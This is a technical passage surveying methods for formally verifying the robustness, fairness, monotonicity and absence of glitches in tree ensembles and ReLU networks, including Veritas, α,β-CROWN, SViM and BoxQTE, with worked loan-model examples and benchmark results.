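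The 2024 version of Veritas handles all the classes at once. In each state, it adds up the highest reachable values for the target class, and does the same with the lowest reachable values for each other class. The score is the target's sum minus the largest of the other sums. If the score is negative, the ensemble cannot predict the target class for any input in the box.

For the original forest, the first state allows a sum of up to 18 for class 0 and at least 3 and 5 for the other two classes. The score is 18 − 5 = 13, so class 0 seems possible. Splitting on Tree 2 settles the matter:

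| State | Class 0, at most | Class 1, at least | Class 2, at least | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height below 200 | 15 | 6 | 18 | −3 |
| Height 200 or more, age below 50 | 16 | 20 | 8 | −4 |
| Height 200 or more, age 50 or more | 18 | 19 | 13 | −1 |

All three scores are negative, which proves that the forest never predicts class 0. In the changed forest, the last score becomes 18 − 17 = 1. Veritas expands that state next and finds the 51-year-old.

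Veritas can use the same search to minimize the original class's lead over its strongest rival. If the minimum is positive, the prediction cannot change. A variant of this search checks whether a class can ever be the least likely one.

Devos and colleagues ran 136,000 targeted checks on seven datasets with 4 to 26 classes. Excluding a simple synthetic dataset, the pairwise method failed to settle 7% to 30% of the checks for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for random forests. The paper's introduction describes the 7% to 30% as incorrect results, while its table labels them inconclusive. Whether they lead to errors depends on how a user interprets them. A user who assumes that the target class is reachable whenever every pairwise check succeeds would be wrong in up to 16% of the checks for boosted trees and in 6% to 21% for random forests. If any pairwise check fails, the target class is always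 unreachable.

This also affects the digit experiment in the 2020 preprint, which compared one target digit with the original. Its radii show when the target's score overtakes the original digit's, but a third digit could still have the highest score at that point.

Checking all classes at once is slower with boosted trees, because each class has its own ensemble. For 26 letters with 20 trees each, Veritas searches 520 trees instead of the 40 in a pairwise check. The average time per problem was 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.02 for all the pairwise checks together. A random forest uses the same trees for every class, and on the letters, checking all classes at once took a tenth of the time of the pairwise checks. Devos and colleagues kept the models small enough that no check timed out, so these times do not show how the method performs on large ensembles.

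### Many checks on one model

A bank that tests its model on 10,000 applicants runs 10,000 similar searches, and Veritas normally starts each one from scratch. The verification of action policies by Jain and colleagues also involves repeated checks. Cascioli and colleagues found that counterexamples for one model tend to change the same few features. On handwritten digits and web spam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the counterexamples.

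Their method restricts the search to those features. It fixes all the others at the applicant's values and removes the branches that the applicant can no longer reach. If debt stays at 38 in the loan model, Tree 2 always gives +1.5, and Tree 3 gives −2 for incomes below 35 and +1 otherwise. With a permitted change of 7, the search on these smaller trees still finds the rejection at an income of 29.

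Any counterexample found in the smaller trees is also valid for the full model, because it does not reach the removed branches. However, finding no counterexample in the smaller trees does not prove that the full model has none. For example, if the bank fixed income instead of debt, the search would find no rejection, although one exists.

The features are chosen as follows:

1. Run the full search for 100 test cases and rank the features by how often the counterexamples change them.
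2. Keep the top 5% and run the restricted search on another 100 cases, using the full search wherever it finds nothing.
3. Count how often the restricted search missed a counterexample. Accept the features if a statistical test shows, with 90% confidence, that the rate of misses is below 25%.
4. Otherwise, repeat the test with the top 10%, 20% and 30%. If these fail too, use the top 40%.

This procedure kept an average of 17% of the features. The restricted search missed 7.5% of counterexamples on average and 17.1% in the worst experiment. The bank can accept these misses or use a mixed method, which runs the full search whenever the restricted one finds nothing or times out. The mixed method finds a counterexample whenever the full search would.

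Cascioli and colleagues tested both options on ten datasets, with Veritas and with the integer program. Across all experiments, the restricted search was 9 times as fast as the full search on average, and the mixed method was 4 times as fast. The table shows some of the results for 10,000 checks with Veritas. The boosted ensembles had 50 trees of depth 6, and the random forests had 50 trees of depth 10.

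| Dataset | Boosted, full search | Boosted, restricted | Boosted, mixed | Forest, full search | Forest, restricted | Forest, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 5 s | 1.7× | 1.4× | 45 s | 6.0× | 2.9× |
| Digits | 48 s | 2.5× | 2.1× | 3.3 min | 3.2× | 2.9× |
| MiniBooNE | 1.2 min | 8.4× | 5.9× | 12.9 min | 11.8× | 6.4× |
| HIGGS | 20 s | 2.9× | 2.4× | 41.8 min | 21.4× | 2.5× |
| Vehicle | 19.4 min | 15.6× | 1.9× | 42.8 min | 9.1× | 1.1× |

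Even the full search is fast enough for most banks on models of this size. Random forests took longer than boosted ensembles on all ten datasets, as Gerlach and colleagues also found with the integer program. But the forests in these experiments were deeper, and on some datasets the permitted changes were larger.

When the mixed method has to fall back often, it saves much less time than the restricted search. For the vehicle forest, the restricted search found nothing or timed out in about a third of cases, and the mixed method lost almost all of the time savings.

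These experiments provide little evidence about models that pass most of their checks. With Veritas and boosted trees, almost every test case had a counterexample, because the permitted changes were large compared with the models' robustness. The mixed method saves time only when the restricted search finds a counterexample. If no permitted change can reverse an applicant's approval, the restricted search finds nothing and the full search must still run, so the mixed method takes slightly longer than the full search alone. A bank can therefore use it to find weaknesses in a model or to produce altered examples for retraining, but not to produce certificates faster.

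The method is also unsuitable for measuring the distance to the nearest counterexample. That counterexample may require changing a feature that the restricted search holds fixed, and then the reported distance is too large and the model looks more robust than it is. Cascioli and colleagues found no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features or with only categorical features, so many small credit models would not reliably benefit. They tested only two-class models and the L-infinity norm.

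## Checking one prediction of a neural network

To check an approval by a ReLU network, a verifier again looks for the lowest score that the permitted changes allow. A network has no leaves to combine, so the verifier has to consider which units are active and which output zero.

For many units, a verifier doesn't have to consider both the active and inactive cases, because no permitted change can switch the unit from one to the other. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call a unit stably active if no permitted change makes its input negative, stably inactive if none makes it positive, and unstable otherwise. The small loan network has one unit that is active when income is above 30 and one that is active when debt is above 40. If our applicant's income of 36 and debt of 38 may each change by up to 3, the income unit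 is stably active, because income stays at 33 or more. The debt unit is unstable, because debt can be anywhere from 35 to 41. If each may change by up to 7, both units are unstable.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method passes a range for each value through the network, one layer at a time. Each range has a center and a radius. A layer with weights W and constants b turns centers m and radii r into

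new centers = W m + b, new radii = |W| r,

where |W| contains the same weights without their minus signs. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. All this takes about as much work as running the network twice.

In the loan network with a permitted change of 3, the income unit outputs 3 to 9 and the debt unit 0 to 1. The lowest score is 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 − 1 = 0.25, so the approval is safe. This bound is exact because the two units depend on different features, so one applicant can have the worst value of both.

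The ranges can become too wide when units share a feature. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output has to stay positive:

output = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which does not verify the prediction. The bound is loose because the two units cannot both output 1 for the same input. The first reaches 1 only at x = 1, and the second only at x = −1. The crude method for trees makes the same error when it adds the values of leaves that no applicant can reach together.

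Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. From 0 to 1, the second unit outputs zero and the lower bound is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. From −1 to 0, the first unit outputs zero and the bound is again 0.5. The two halves cover every input, so the output is always positive.

### Linear bounds

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which proves the same requirement without splitting. It replaces each unstable unit with two straight lines, one below the ReLU and one above it. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, the lines are

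αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l), with α between 0 and 1.

In the example, both units have l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When CROWN adds these two upper bounds, x cancels and the sum is 1. The output is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for every x, and 0.5 is its true minimum. Interval propagation keeps only the bounds 0 and 1 for each unit, so it misses this cancellation.

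In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backward. It replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with its upper line if the unit lowers the score and with its lower line if the unit raises it. It then does the same for each earlier layer until only the features remain. The result is a linear formula that never exceeds the network's score. Over a box, this formula reaches its minimum with every feature at one end of its range. The minimum over an L1 or L2 ball has a similar formula, so those norms are no harder for CROWN than L-infinity. Most tree verifiers, by contrast, work with boxes. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units.

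CROWN also needs l and u for every hidden unit. It finds them by the same backward procedure, treating each hidden unit in turn as if it were the output.

### Splitting on units

If the linear bound is inconclusive, the verifier can use branch and bound. It splits the range of a feature, as in the example, or an unstable unit, which it assumes to be active in one case and inactive in the other. It then bounds each case, sets aside those with a positive bound and splits the others again. When a case has no unstable units left, the network is linear in that case and the verifier can find the exact minimum. The search is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but *k* unstable units can lead to 2^*k* cases.

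Splitting features suits networks with few input features. Halving each feature's range once gives 32 boxes for 5 features, but about 10²³⁶ for an image with 784 pixels, so for images the tools usually split units instead.

Verification time also depends on which unit is split. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared two rules for choosing the unit on a network that classifies small photographs. One rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound. The other uses such estimates to shortlist the most promising splits, then calculates the bound for each before choosing. The second rule cut the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

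### How α,β-CROWN works

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has been the leading tool of recent years and came first again in the 2026 competition. It adds several improvements to linear bounds and splitting. A second example, with x again between −1 and 1, shows how they work:

output = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The true minimum is 0.2, but interval propagation gives −0.3. Call the two units A and B. The input of B ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so its upper line is 0.25(x + 1). With αx as the lower line for A, CROWN finds that

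output ≥ 0.2 + αx − 0.25(x + 1) = (α − 0.25)x − 0.05.

With α = 0, this bound falls to −0.3 at x = 1, and with α = 1 it falls to −0.8 at x = −1. The best choice is α = 0.25, which gives −0.05 everywhere. The "α" in the tool's name refers to its search for good slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool stays sound even if the search stops early.

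Since −0.05 is still inconclusive, the tool splits on A. The lower bounds in the two cases depend on how much of the new information it uses:

| Information used after the split | A inactive (x ≤ 0) | A active (x ≥ 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new formula for A | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Also the condition on x | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Also a new range for B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the verifier treats A's output as either 0 or x, but it still allows x to take any value from −1 to 1. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that splitting a unit may therefore fail to tighten the bounds directly.

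Wang and colleagues fix this with β, a multiplier that brings the condition into the bound. When A is inactive, the bound is −0.25x − 0.05. Adding βx, with β at least 0, can only lower it where x ≤ 0, so the bound stays valid there. Setting β = 0.25 cancels x and leaves a bound of −0.05. The multipliers also help detect impossible cases. For A to be inactive and B active, x would have to be both at most 0 and at least 0.5, and the tool can then raise the bound without limit by increasing the multipliers. Plain CROWN cannot detect such cases, which is why, as Wang and colleagues note, combining it with splitting does not give a complete verifier.

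With β alone, the tool would also have to split on B. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), the newer technique in the last row, avoids this. It uses the condition x ≤ 0 to clip the box to the range from −1 to 0, where the input of B is at most −0.5. B is therefore stably inactive, and the bound rises to 0.2. In the other case, the clipped box gives B a tighter upper line, and the bound is again 0.2.

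Recomputing every range from scratch can take 10 seconds per case in a large network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units. Clipping instead evaluates the linear formulas from the first pass over the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds. The same update is simpler in an ensemble, where the verifier only compares the smaller box with the intervals of the remaining leaves.

Checking fewer cases doesn't always take less time. On a benchmark about the stability of network controllers, the more thorough of two forms of clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems, the same form halved the number of cases but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. The lighter form, which only shrinks the box, took about 1,200 seconds.

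α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that relate several units to one another. In the second example, B can be active only if A is. The integer program for trees contains a constraint of the same kind, which says that an income below 30 is also below 35.

Much of the tool's speed comes from bounding many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). In experiments by Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases per check in an average of 226 seconds. An older verifier that used the same splitting rule but a general linear-programming solver examined about 1,000 in 2,368 seconds. The older verifier's figures come from earlier publications, so hardware may explain some of the difference.

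On one network for handwritten digits, linear bounds alone proved 1% of 200 test images robust, and splitting with β raised this to 70.5%. Zhou and colleagues reported 76% after adding cutting planes. No verifier could prove more than 76.5%, because the network misclassifies the other images or an attack succeeds on them.

### Integer programming for small networks

Tjeng and colleagues translate a ReLU network into a mixed-integer linear program. Each unstable unit gets a variable *a*, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, its output y satisfies

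y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. Stable units don't need this variable. If the solver allows *a* to be a fraction, the highest possible y lies on CROWN's upper line, so the solver's first answer in the first example is 0.5.

The method depends on tight bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues compute them with interval arithmetic first and use slower linear programs only for units that still appear unstable. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of only the permitted changes to each image, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. With tight bounds, they checked networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of which were stable. For one digit classifier, they found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the others had none. α,β-CROWN now uses integer programming for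 smaller networks and computes l and u with its own linear bounding method.

### Reachable sets

Some verifiers compute the set of outputs that the permitted inputs can produce, or a larger set that contains it, and check whether it includes a forbidden output. The simplest such set is the box from interval propagation. A zonotope is more precise. It consists of a center and several directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Different units can share these numbers, so the zonotope preserves some of the relationships between them. In the first example,

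ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁ and ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Again x cancels, and the output lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which is its exact range.

A star set adds linear constraints on the multipliers, so it can describe a piece of the input space exactly. An exact analysis splits the set wherever a unit is unstable, as branch and bound does. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, use zonotopes. Stony Brook University's nnenum and Vanderbilt University's NNV mainly use star sets. In its exact mode, NNV can return the complete set of counterexamples, so a bank could see every permitted change that leads to a rejection. NNV also has a statistical mode for larger networks, but Ladner and colleagues note that its guarantees are only probabilistic, so a pass in that mode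 is not a certificate.

### Which networks the tools accept

In 2018, CROWN could handle smooth units such as the sigmoid by bounding them with different lines. α,β-CROWN now accepts convolutional, residual and recurrent networks as well as Transformers, with many kinds of unit, and PyRAT has a similar range. Other tools support less, such as the University of Kent's Bright, which currently handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A typical network for loan data has a few fully connected layers of ReLUs, which almost every tool can read.

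It is much easier for a verifier to accept a network as input than to prove something about it. On a benchmark of small vision Transformers, Zhou and colleagues proved 61% of the cases, although no known attack succeeded on any of them. Splitting also simplifies smooth units less, because a sigmoid is still curved after the split.

### What makes a network hard to check

The difficulty of the check depends more on the number of unstable units than on the total number of units. Allowing larger changes to the input makes more units unstable and widens the gap between the two lines around each unstable unit. As with trees, a prediction that is far from a tie is easier to check.

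More features widen the ranges too. If every weight is 0.1 and every feature may change by 0.1, the input to a first-layer unit can change by up to 0.05 with 5 features and up to 7.84 with 784.

Errors accumulate with depth because loose ranges in one layer produce looser ranges in the next. Wang and colleagues tested digit-recognition networks with 100 units per layer. With five layers, they proved 69.9% of the images robust, and attacks showed that at most 84.2% could be robust. With eight layers, the figures were 62.0% and 82.0%, so the share of undecided images grew from about 14% to 20%. The deeper network also had more units, which probably explains part of the increase.

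### Training for certification

Ordinary training does nothing to keep units stable or bounds tight. Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs that an attack has found, makes the network harder to attack successfully but often not much easier to verify. Certified training computes bounds on the output during training and penalizes the network when they do not prove that it predicts the correct class.

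The most successful methods use interval propagation for these bounds, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out. This is surprising, because intervals are the loosest bounds available. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes their success to the fact that they change more smoothly as training adjusts the weights. Recent methods combine the two kinds of training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes

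w × (loss from the bounds) + (1 − w) × (loss under attack),

where a larger w favors provability and a smaller one usually favors accuracy.

De Palma first trained a network against attacks, then trained a second one for certification and to match the first one's internal features. The table compares the two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. A permitted change of 2 means that each color value may change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

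| Permitted change | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Against attacks | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | For certification | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8 | Against attacks | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8 | For certification | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

At a change of 2, the two networks resist attacks almost equally well, but the verifier can prove that resistance for only one of them. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from the verifier's limits rather than a weakness in the model. Making robustness provable lowered ordinary accuracy by about 7 points at a change of 2 and 23 points at a change of 8.

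Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared four certified training methods over a range of trade-offs between accuracy and provability in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. At a change of 8, they found little progress since the first method based on intervals. They also found that earlier studies had overstated their results by choosing training settings on the test images; choosing the settings on separate images always gave worse trade-offs. Their experiments used only images and L-infinity changes, so a bank cannot infer from them how much accuracy a certified loan network would lose.

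Certified training also makes long searches less useful. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, and the best trade-offs stayed the same. For the networks trained with MTL-IBP and a permitted change of 2, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

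## Checking requirements over all possible inputs

A bank that certifies its decisions on 10,000 test applicants gets 10,000 boxes, and the decision provably stays the same within each one. A new applicant is covered only if their row lies in one of these boxes. The certificate for our applicant with income 36 and debt 38 covers incomes from 31 to 41 and debts from 33 to 43, so it doesn't cover someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 20. If each box spans 5% of the range of each of 20 features, all 10,000 together fill at most about one part in 10²² of the input space.

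If the test applicants are a random sample and 99% of them pass, the bank can still estimate that about 99% of similar future applicants will pass. This estimate fails when the population changes or when a fraudster chooses the inputs, and it doesn't show which applicants are in the other 1%.

A global property is a requirement on all possible inputs. Some concern one applicant at a time, such as the earlier rule that no applicant with an income above 50 is rejected. The verifiers from earlier sections can check these properties by starting from a very large box. The properties below compare two or three applicants, none of whom the bank knows in advance.

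### Four global properties

Let T(x) be the ensemble's total for applicant x, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) convert a total into a probability of approval.

- **Sensitivity.** As before, a model is sensitive to chosen features if changing them alone can change a decision. Ahmad and colleagues also define a stricter version with a gap p, which counts a pair of applicants only if σ(T(x)) ≥ 0.5 + p for one applicant and σ(T(x′)) ≤ 0.5 − p for the other.
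- **Individual fairness with tolerance.** Two applicants with different protected features must get the same decision even if each other feature *i* differs by up to a tolerance εᵢ. Without the tolerance, a bank could treat a man and a woman differently as long as their incomes differed by one euro.
- **Monotonicity.** If x and x′ differ only in income and x′ earns more, then T(x′) ≥ T(x).
- **Absence of glitches.** A glitch is a short range of one feature in which the output swings one way and then back.

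The three-tree loan model is sensitive to income but not to debt, which never changes its decision. It is also monotone, since its total never falls as income increases and never rises as debt increases.

It has no glitches either, but adding a tree could create one. Suppose the new tree gives −1 for incomes from 32 to below 33 and 0 otherwise. The ensemble then rejects an applicant with an income of 32.5, who scores −0.5, but approves applicants with 31.5 and 33.5, who score 0.5. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of a glitch as the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points. Here both jumps are 1 and the outer points can be barely more than 1 apart, so the size is about 1 per thousand euros.

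### Why global robustness needs a confidence threshold

Global robustness requires that a small change never alters the decision for any applicant. The loan model fails this requirement at any tolerance because it rejects an income just below 30 and approves an income of 30. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any model that approves some incomes and rejects others, with all else equal, has a point where the decision switches, and applicants on either side of it can be arbitrarily close. Only a model whose decisions don't depend on any continuous feature can meet the requirement.

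Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, use a repair that Anagha Athavale and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2024. The confidence of a decision is σ(T(x)) for an approval and 1 − σ(T(x)) for a rejection, and the requirement applies only to applicants whose confidence exceeds a threshold κ:

if |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ εᵢ for every feature and confidence(x) > κ, then x and x′ get the same decision.

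For individual fairness, the protected features are exempt from the tolerance and at least one of them must differ.

The loan model shows that the repair depends on how confidence behaves near the boundary:

| Income | Debt | Total | Decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 30 | any | −2.5 | reject | 92% |
| 30 to below 35 | any | 0.5 | approve | 62% |
| 35 or more | below 40 | 3.5 | approve | 97% |
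| 35 or more | 40 or more | 1 | approve | 73% |

With κ = 0.7, the model still fails, because it rejects with 92% confidence an applicant who has an income of 29.99 and is ten euros away from approval. With κ = 0.93, the requirement holds for changes of up to 5, but it covers only applicants with incomes of at least 35 and debts below 40, none of whom the model rejects.

The small ReLU network does better here. A confidence of 70% corresponds to a score of 0.85 or −0.85, and the score can change by at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 when both features change by 1. With κ = 0.7, the network is therefore robust to all changes of up to 1.1 in each feature. A network's score is continuous, so its confidence must fall to 50% at the decision boundary, while a tree ensemble can jump from a confident rejection to an approval.

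Exempting cases below the confidence threshold is reasonable if the bank sends them to a loan officer. If the program decides those cases too, the requirement leaves out the applicants whose decisions are easiest to change.

### Searching for a pair with Veritas and SensPB

For pairs of applicants, Devos and colleagues use Veritas to maximize T(x₂) − T(x₁) under conditions that link the two. The search adds a leaf for the first applicant, then one for the second.

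The largest difference doesn't settle whether a decision can change. If debt is free and income is the same for both applicants, the largest difference in the loan model is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, yet both applicants get the loan. An upper limit on the difference can still serve as a proof. A pair with gap p must have totals of at least δ and at most −δ, where

δ = ln((0.5 + p)/(0.5 − p)).

For p = 0.15, δ is about 0.62, so a largest difference below 1.24 would rule out every such pair.

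SensPB, by Ahmad and colleagues, checks the decisions directly. It encodes the problem as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. As in Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program, each threshold gets a variable. The two applicants share the variables for every feature that must stay the same and have separate ones for the protected features. If the loan model were checked for sensitivity to debt, the applicants would share the variables for "income below 30" and "income below 35", and each would have a separate variable for "debt below 40".

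SensPB also multiplies the leaf values by a precision factor and rounds them to whole numbers, always in the direction that makes a violation easier to find, so a result of "not sensitive" is a proof. A reported pair may narrowly miss the required gap, but the bank can check it by running the model on both inputs. With 60 trees and the precision used in the experiments, rounding changes the totals by at most 0.1.

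Ahmad and colleagues checked one feature at a time with p = 0.15 and a limit of one hour. The table gives average times per feature.

| Model | Trees × depth | SensPB | Veritas | SMT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust training | 4 × 5 | 2.7 s | 2.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Diabetes, ordinary training | 20 × 5 | 5.9 s | 198 s | 57 s |
| RNA sequences | 80 × 4 | 8.3 s | 346 s | 106 s |
| Two digits | 50 × 6 | 15 s | timed out | timed out |
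| IJCNN1 | 60 × 8 | 330 s | out of memory | timed out |
| HIGGS | 100 × 8 | 1,188 s | timed out | timed out |

Veritas had the harder task, because it had to find the largest difference while SensPB could stop at the first suitable pair. This difference in tasks doesn't explain Veritas's results on the digits and HIGGS, where it found no pair within the hour. SensPB also ran out of time on at least one feature of IJCNN1 and HIGGS.

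On IJCNN1, raising the gap p from 0.1 to 0.4 increased SensPB's running time from 16 seconds to 1,100 seconds. Many trained models fail this kind of check. The RNA model was sensitive to all eight of its features. The breast cancer model was sensitive to 36% of its features after ordinary training and 18% after robust training.

### SViM and pairs near real data

SViM, by Varshney and colleagues, returns to integer programming. It makes two copies of Kantchelian and colleagues' program and adds facts that the solver would otherwise have to derive. If the path to a leaf never tests a protected feature, either both applicants reach that leaf or neither does, so the leaf's value cancels when the program subtracts one total from the other. For sensitivity to debt, all of Tree 1 cancels, as does Tree 3's leaf for incomes of 35 or more, leaving four of the seven leaves. SViM also has the solver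 maximize the difference between the totals, which steers it toward pairs with different decisions. Neither the added facts nor this objective excludes any valid pair.

In 1,290 checks of two-class models, each on one processor core with a one-hour limit, SViM never timed out. SensPB timed out 205 times and the plain two-copy program 153 times. On average, SViM was about five times as fast as SensPB. SViM also handles models with more than two classes. Varshney and colleagues adapted Veritas to that task, but it timed out on all but two of the problems.

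The headline figure of "up to 800 trees of depth 8" combines the tree count of one set of models with the depth of another. The models with 800 trees, trained on German credit data, had a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and the models of depth 8 had 60 trees. The 800-tree models are closer to what a lender would use, so the result is still relevant to credit scoring.

Letting more features vary made the checks faster. With five protected features instead of one, the two applicants share fewer features, so the solver has fewer shared values to search.

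A solver that can choose any two applicants often picks people who could hardly exist. SViM uses two methods to keep its counterexamples closer to the data. The first estimates from the training data how common each interval of each feature is, multiplies these shares as if the features were independent, and looks for the pair with the highest product. The second finds boxes, defined by up to three features, that contain no training data, and excludes them from the search. The average distance from the data to the counterexample's region fell from 0.57 to 0.26 with the first method, to 0.31 with the second, and to 0.17 with both.

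Preferring common values only ranks the pairs, so if SViM finds no pair, none exists. Excluding empty boxes is riskier, like any rule mined from data, because finding no pair then rules out pairs only in the remaining space. A bank that wants a certificate should run the check without the exclusions, then apply them to find a more informative example.

### Finding glitches with Vikriti

Robustness violations, where a model makes different decisions for very similar inputs, are often legitimate. Chandra and colleagues searched for them around sampled test cases in a diabetes model and found 392. In 389 of these, the training data also contained patients with different labels within the same small distance. Monotonicity violations can be legitimate too, since a risk may rise with age and then fall. A glitch combines both kinds of violation within a short range, so it is less likely to be legitimate.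 The diabetes model had 23 glitches near the sampled cases.

Vikriti finds glitches with three linked copies of the integer program, one for each point. Chandra and colleagues ran it on 15 models of 4 to 1,000 trees, with a time limit of 5,000 seconds, and found at least one glitch in every model. A bankruptcy prediction model with 200 trees of depth 5 had glitches in all 16 features, and each check took 39 seconds on average. An SMT solver finished none of those checks. Finding the largest glitch in a model is harder than finding one above a given size, and Vikriti timed out on five of the 15 models when searching for the largest.

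Their most striking example comes from a model that estimates whether a breast tumor is malignant. One of its features measures how many concave points the cell boundaries have, and more of them usually indicate a higher risk. With all other features fixed, the model's output changed as follows:

| Concave points | Predicted probability of malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.0507 | 80% |
| 0.0526 | 29% |
| 0.0539 | 71% |

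Three oncologists independently confirmed that this is an anomaly, which is good evidence that the pattern is medically wrong, but not that a real patient would encounter it.

### Measuring how much of the input space is affected

A single violating pair does not distinguish a model with one odd corner from a model that is unfair to a tenth of all possible applicants. BoxQTE, by Zhao and colleagues, measures the affected share:

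share = volume of violating inputs / volume of inputs with confidence above κ.

Suppose incomes in the loan model run from 0 to 200 and may change by 1. Without a confidence threshold, incomes from 29 to 31 violate the requirement, which is 1% of the range. With κ = 0.7, incomes from 30 to below 35 no longer count, so only those from 29 to 30 violate it. They make up 1/195, or about 0.5%, of the remaining range.

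BoxQTE uses an SMT solver to find two output configurations with different decisions whose boxes lie within the tolerance of each other. It then calculates which part of the first box is close enough to the second, and repeats this for other pairs. Because it tracks the volume not yet examined, it can give upper and lower bounds on the share at any time.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on boosted ensembles with 50 trees of depth 3, using up to 17 parallel tasks and a limit of ten minutes. It found the exact share in all 25 experiments, in 131 seconds on average. They also adapted a method from neural networks that keeps splitting the input space until each part is free of violations. The best version of that method finished 9 of the 25 experiments, and no version finished any of the 15 that allowed a tolerance. These are some of BoxQTE's results without a tolerance or a confidence threshold:

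| Data | Protected feature | Share violating | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | age | 0.36% | 26 s |
| Census income | sex | 0% | under 0.1 s |
| Bank marketing | age | 8.17% | 102 s |
| German credit | age | 0.04% | 27 s |
| German credit | sex | 2.19% | 31 s |

Testing can miss violations that occupy only a small share of the input space. For age in the German credit data, four testing tools each ran for an hour and found between 12 and 1,930 violating inputs. On data about law students, two of the four tools found no violations for one protected feature, although 0.09% of the input space violates the requirement.

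BoxQTE's main weakness is that it scales poorly, because the number of pairs of boxes grows steeply with the size of the ensemble. An ensemble of 50 trees of depth 3 is small. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models were not much more accurate on these datasets, but that will not be true of every dataset.

XCount, by Naik and colleagues, handles somewhat larger models by estimating the number of cells between thresholds from which a change in the protected features can move the total by more than a chosen amount. It divides the problem by the values of the protected features, counts the cells in each part and uses random sampling to avoid counting a cell twice. The stated guarantee in the experiments was a 90% probability that the estimate is within 10% of the true count. The estimate is useful for comparing models but does not certify them.

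Naik and colleagues tried XCount on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, allowing 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes for each. It solved 1,552, just under half, while the best general-purpose counting program solved 721. In the experiments, a protected feature could cross only one threshold, which is enough for a yes-or-no feature but not for age.

Neither tool measures the share of people affected. BoxQTE gives equal weight to equal volumes, so an income between 190 and 200 counts as much as one between 30 and 40. XCount gives equal weight to every cell, however narrow. The 8.17% in the bank marketing data is therefore not an estimate of the share of customers treated unfairly. For a feature with two values, such as sex, the bank can find the share among its own applicants without a verifier by switching the value in every row and running the model again.

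### Global proofs for neural networks

The main obstacle is still the need to compare two copies of the model, which limited Katz and colleagues to small networks. Few units are stable over the whole input space, so two copies of a network with 300 ReLUs can leave the verifier with nearly 600 units to split on.

According to Naik and colleagues, Athavale and colleagues extended an existing verifier for local robustness to global properties, using a linear approximation of the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Another tool, Fairify, removes units that stay inactive, then passes the network to an SMT solver. FairQuant calculates the percentages of inputs certified as fair and proved unfair, and leaves the rest undecided when it stops. Zhao and colleagues list no tool that measures such percentages for networks with a confidence threshold.

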